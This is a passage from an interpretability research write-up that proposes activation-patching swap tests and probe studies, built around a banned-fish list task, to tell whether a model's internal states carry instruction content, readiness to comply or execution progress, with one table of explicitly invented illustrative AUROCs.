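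The swap test uses algorithms to distinguish all three readings at once. It copies a candidate state from a donor run into a recipient run with a different instruction. If the state carries content, the model does the donor's task. If it carries an intent, the model becomes more or less reliable at following the recipient's own instruction. If it carries execution state, the model skips or repeats a step.

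The researcher has to choose prompts so that each possibility gives a different result. Suppose that in the recipient run, the model is told to list ten fish but not salmon, and is stopped after line four. In the donor run, it is told to list twelve fish but not trout, and is stopped after line seven. The researcher copies the donor's activation at the line break into the recipient and lets the model finish the list.

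| What the copied state carries | Lines in the finished list | Fish the model avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 10 | Salmon |
| The banned fish | 10 | Trout |
| The number requested (twelve) | 12 | Salmon |
| The number named so far (seven) | 7 | Salmon |
| The number still to name (five) | 9 | Salmon |
| Readiness to comply | 10 | Salmon, more or less reliably than before |

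A list of seven lines means that the model continued as if it had already named seven fish and needed only three more. A list of nine lines is ambiguous, because the copied state could carry either just the number left to name, five, or both the number requested, twelve, and the number already named, seven. Changing the donor can't distinguish these possibilities, because both always leave as many fish to name as the donor had left. Copying only the component that encodes the number named might distinguish them. If the model uses the number requested and the number named separately, the finished list should then have seven lines.

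The intent version needs two donors from prompts with the same unrelated instruction, such as "use no capital letters". The model should nearly always comply in one prompt and rarely in the other. The recipients should include both "never mention salmon" and "mention salmon". If the first donor carries a readiness to comply, it should increase compliance with both instructions relative to the second donor. A state that only makes the word "salmon" less likely would increase compliance with the ban but reduce compliance with the request.

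Patching experiments need three controls. Copying a state between two runs with the same instruction, outcome and stage should change nothing. A random change of the same size as the patch shows how much damage any disturbance of that size does. After the patch, the model should still be able to repeat the recipient run's instruction, since a patch that erased the instruction would look like a loss of intent.

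Researchers have run the content version many times. In one of Pola and Balasubramanian's tasks, the prompt gives the word "moonlight" and asks for its first letter. Copying the state for "last" over the state for "first" in the early layers usually changes the answer from "m" to "t". Their prompts match token for token except at the instruction, and they contain everything needed for the answer, so the model's general knowledge doesn't interfere. These tasks can't test the execution version because one-word answers have no steps to skip. Shan and colleagues' experiment with skipped records comes close to that version, while the intent version has only been proposed.

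A positive result from copying a whole activation is ambiguous, because the copy includes everything else in that activation. If the model ends a list early, the copy may have transferred a general tendency to finish instead of a count. Copying only the component along the candidate direction is more specific, but it can create activations that the model never produces by itself.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because the recipient still has its own prompt and its four fish in context, so the model may recount at line five and recover. The researcher should therefore check the next few predictions as well as the final length. The model may also need the state at several layers together, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues found for instruction vectors, and copying one layer at a time would then miss it.

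### The fish list as a study

The study below is one way to combine these methods, and it requires only an open model. All the sample sizes are suggestions.

The first difficulty is getting enough failures. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models describe a word without using certain forbidden words. Gemma-3-4B obeys 91.2% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B obeys 97.4% of the time with reasoning on. At 91% compliance, a hundred lists would contain about nine failures. With so few, the AUROC of a useless probe would have a standard error of 0.10, so a score of 0.35 or 0.65 would be unsurprising.

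A pilot should therefore try harder requests, such as fish from Scottish rivers, until about a fifth of the lists break the ban, and record the line on which each failure occurs. If nearly all the failures come on line one, as with forbidden letters, line six is too late to look for a forecast. A few hundred lists written without any ban would show how often the model avoids the fish by chance. In *Don't Say It!*, Gemma avoids the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions even without an instruction to avoid them.

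The main study could combine two bans (salmon or trout) with two lengths (ten or twelve) and word each combination 50 ways, giving 200 prompts. Fifty samples of each prompt would give 10,000 lists, of which about 2,000 would break the ban. Suppose 600 of those first break it after line six. At the end of line six, these 600 lists still comply, so the study would compare them with the 8,000 that never break the ban.

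Half the wordings are for training and half for testing. Each test prompt would then have about three late failures and 40 clean lists. The within-prompt AUROC, averaged over 100 test prompts, would have a standard error of about 0.02 if the true value were 0.5, which is small enough to distinguish a score of 0.55 from chance.

That figure holds only if the prompts are independent, and more samples per prompt can't make up for too few prompts. Ji and colleagues tested whether better probe scores were associated with more successful robot trials, using 36 instructions and 20 trials of each. After they controlled for the model, the association was positive but not statistically significant, because the instructions came from only 15 scenes.

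Two smaller sets complete the data. For a thousand of the lists, the researcher makes edited copies, one with a repeated fish and one with an added comment. Another thousand prompts use new types of instruction, including requests to mention a fish. The table shows what to expect if the model has all three signals and each probe reads only its own. **The numbers are illustrative: they are invented AUROCs, not results.**

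| Comparison at the same point in the response | Content probe | Compliance probe | Execution probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon ban or trout ban, same six fish | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ban kept or later broken, same prompt | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Six different fish or five and a repeat, same prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Comment added or not, same six fish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New type of instruction, followed or not, same prompt | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

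Real results would probably differ from these predictions in informative ways. An execution probe that scored 0.95 on the added comments would be detecting position. A compliance probe that scored 0.65 on the bans and 0.50 on new types would be consistent with a separate forecast for each type, provided that a probe trained on the new types scored higher.

Suppose instead that the content probe scored 0.65 at predicting whether a list would obey or break the ban. The encoding of "never mention salmon" would then be weaker, or different, in the runs that break it. That would favour the view that content and the disposition to comply are one state. A separate compliance probe with the same score might be detecting only the strength of the content.

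The swap test could help decide between them. If the model keeps the salmon ban in 80% of runs to begin with, 500 pairs of runs for each kind of donor would usually be enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. If states from obedient runs of an unrelated instruction produced such a change while the content probe's reading of the ban stayed the same, the strength of the content couldn't be the whole explanation.
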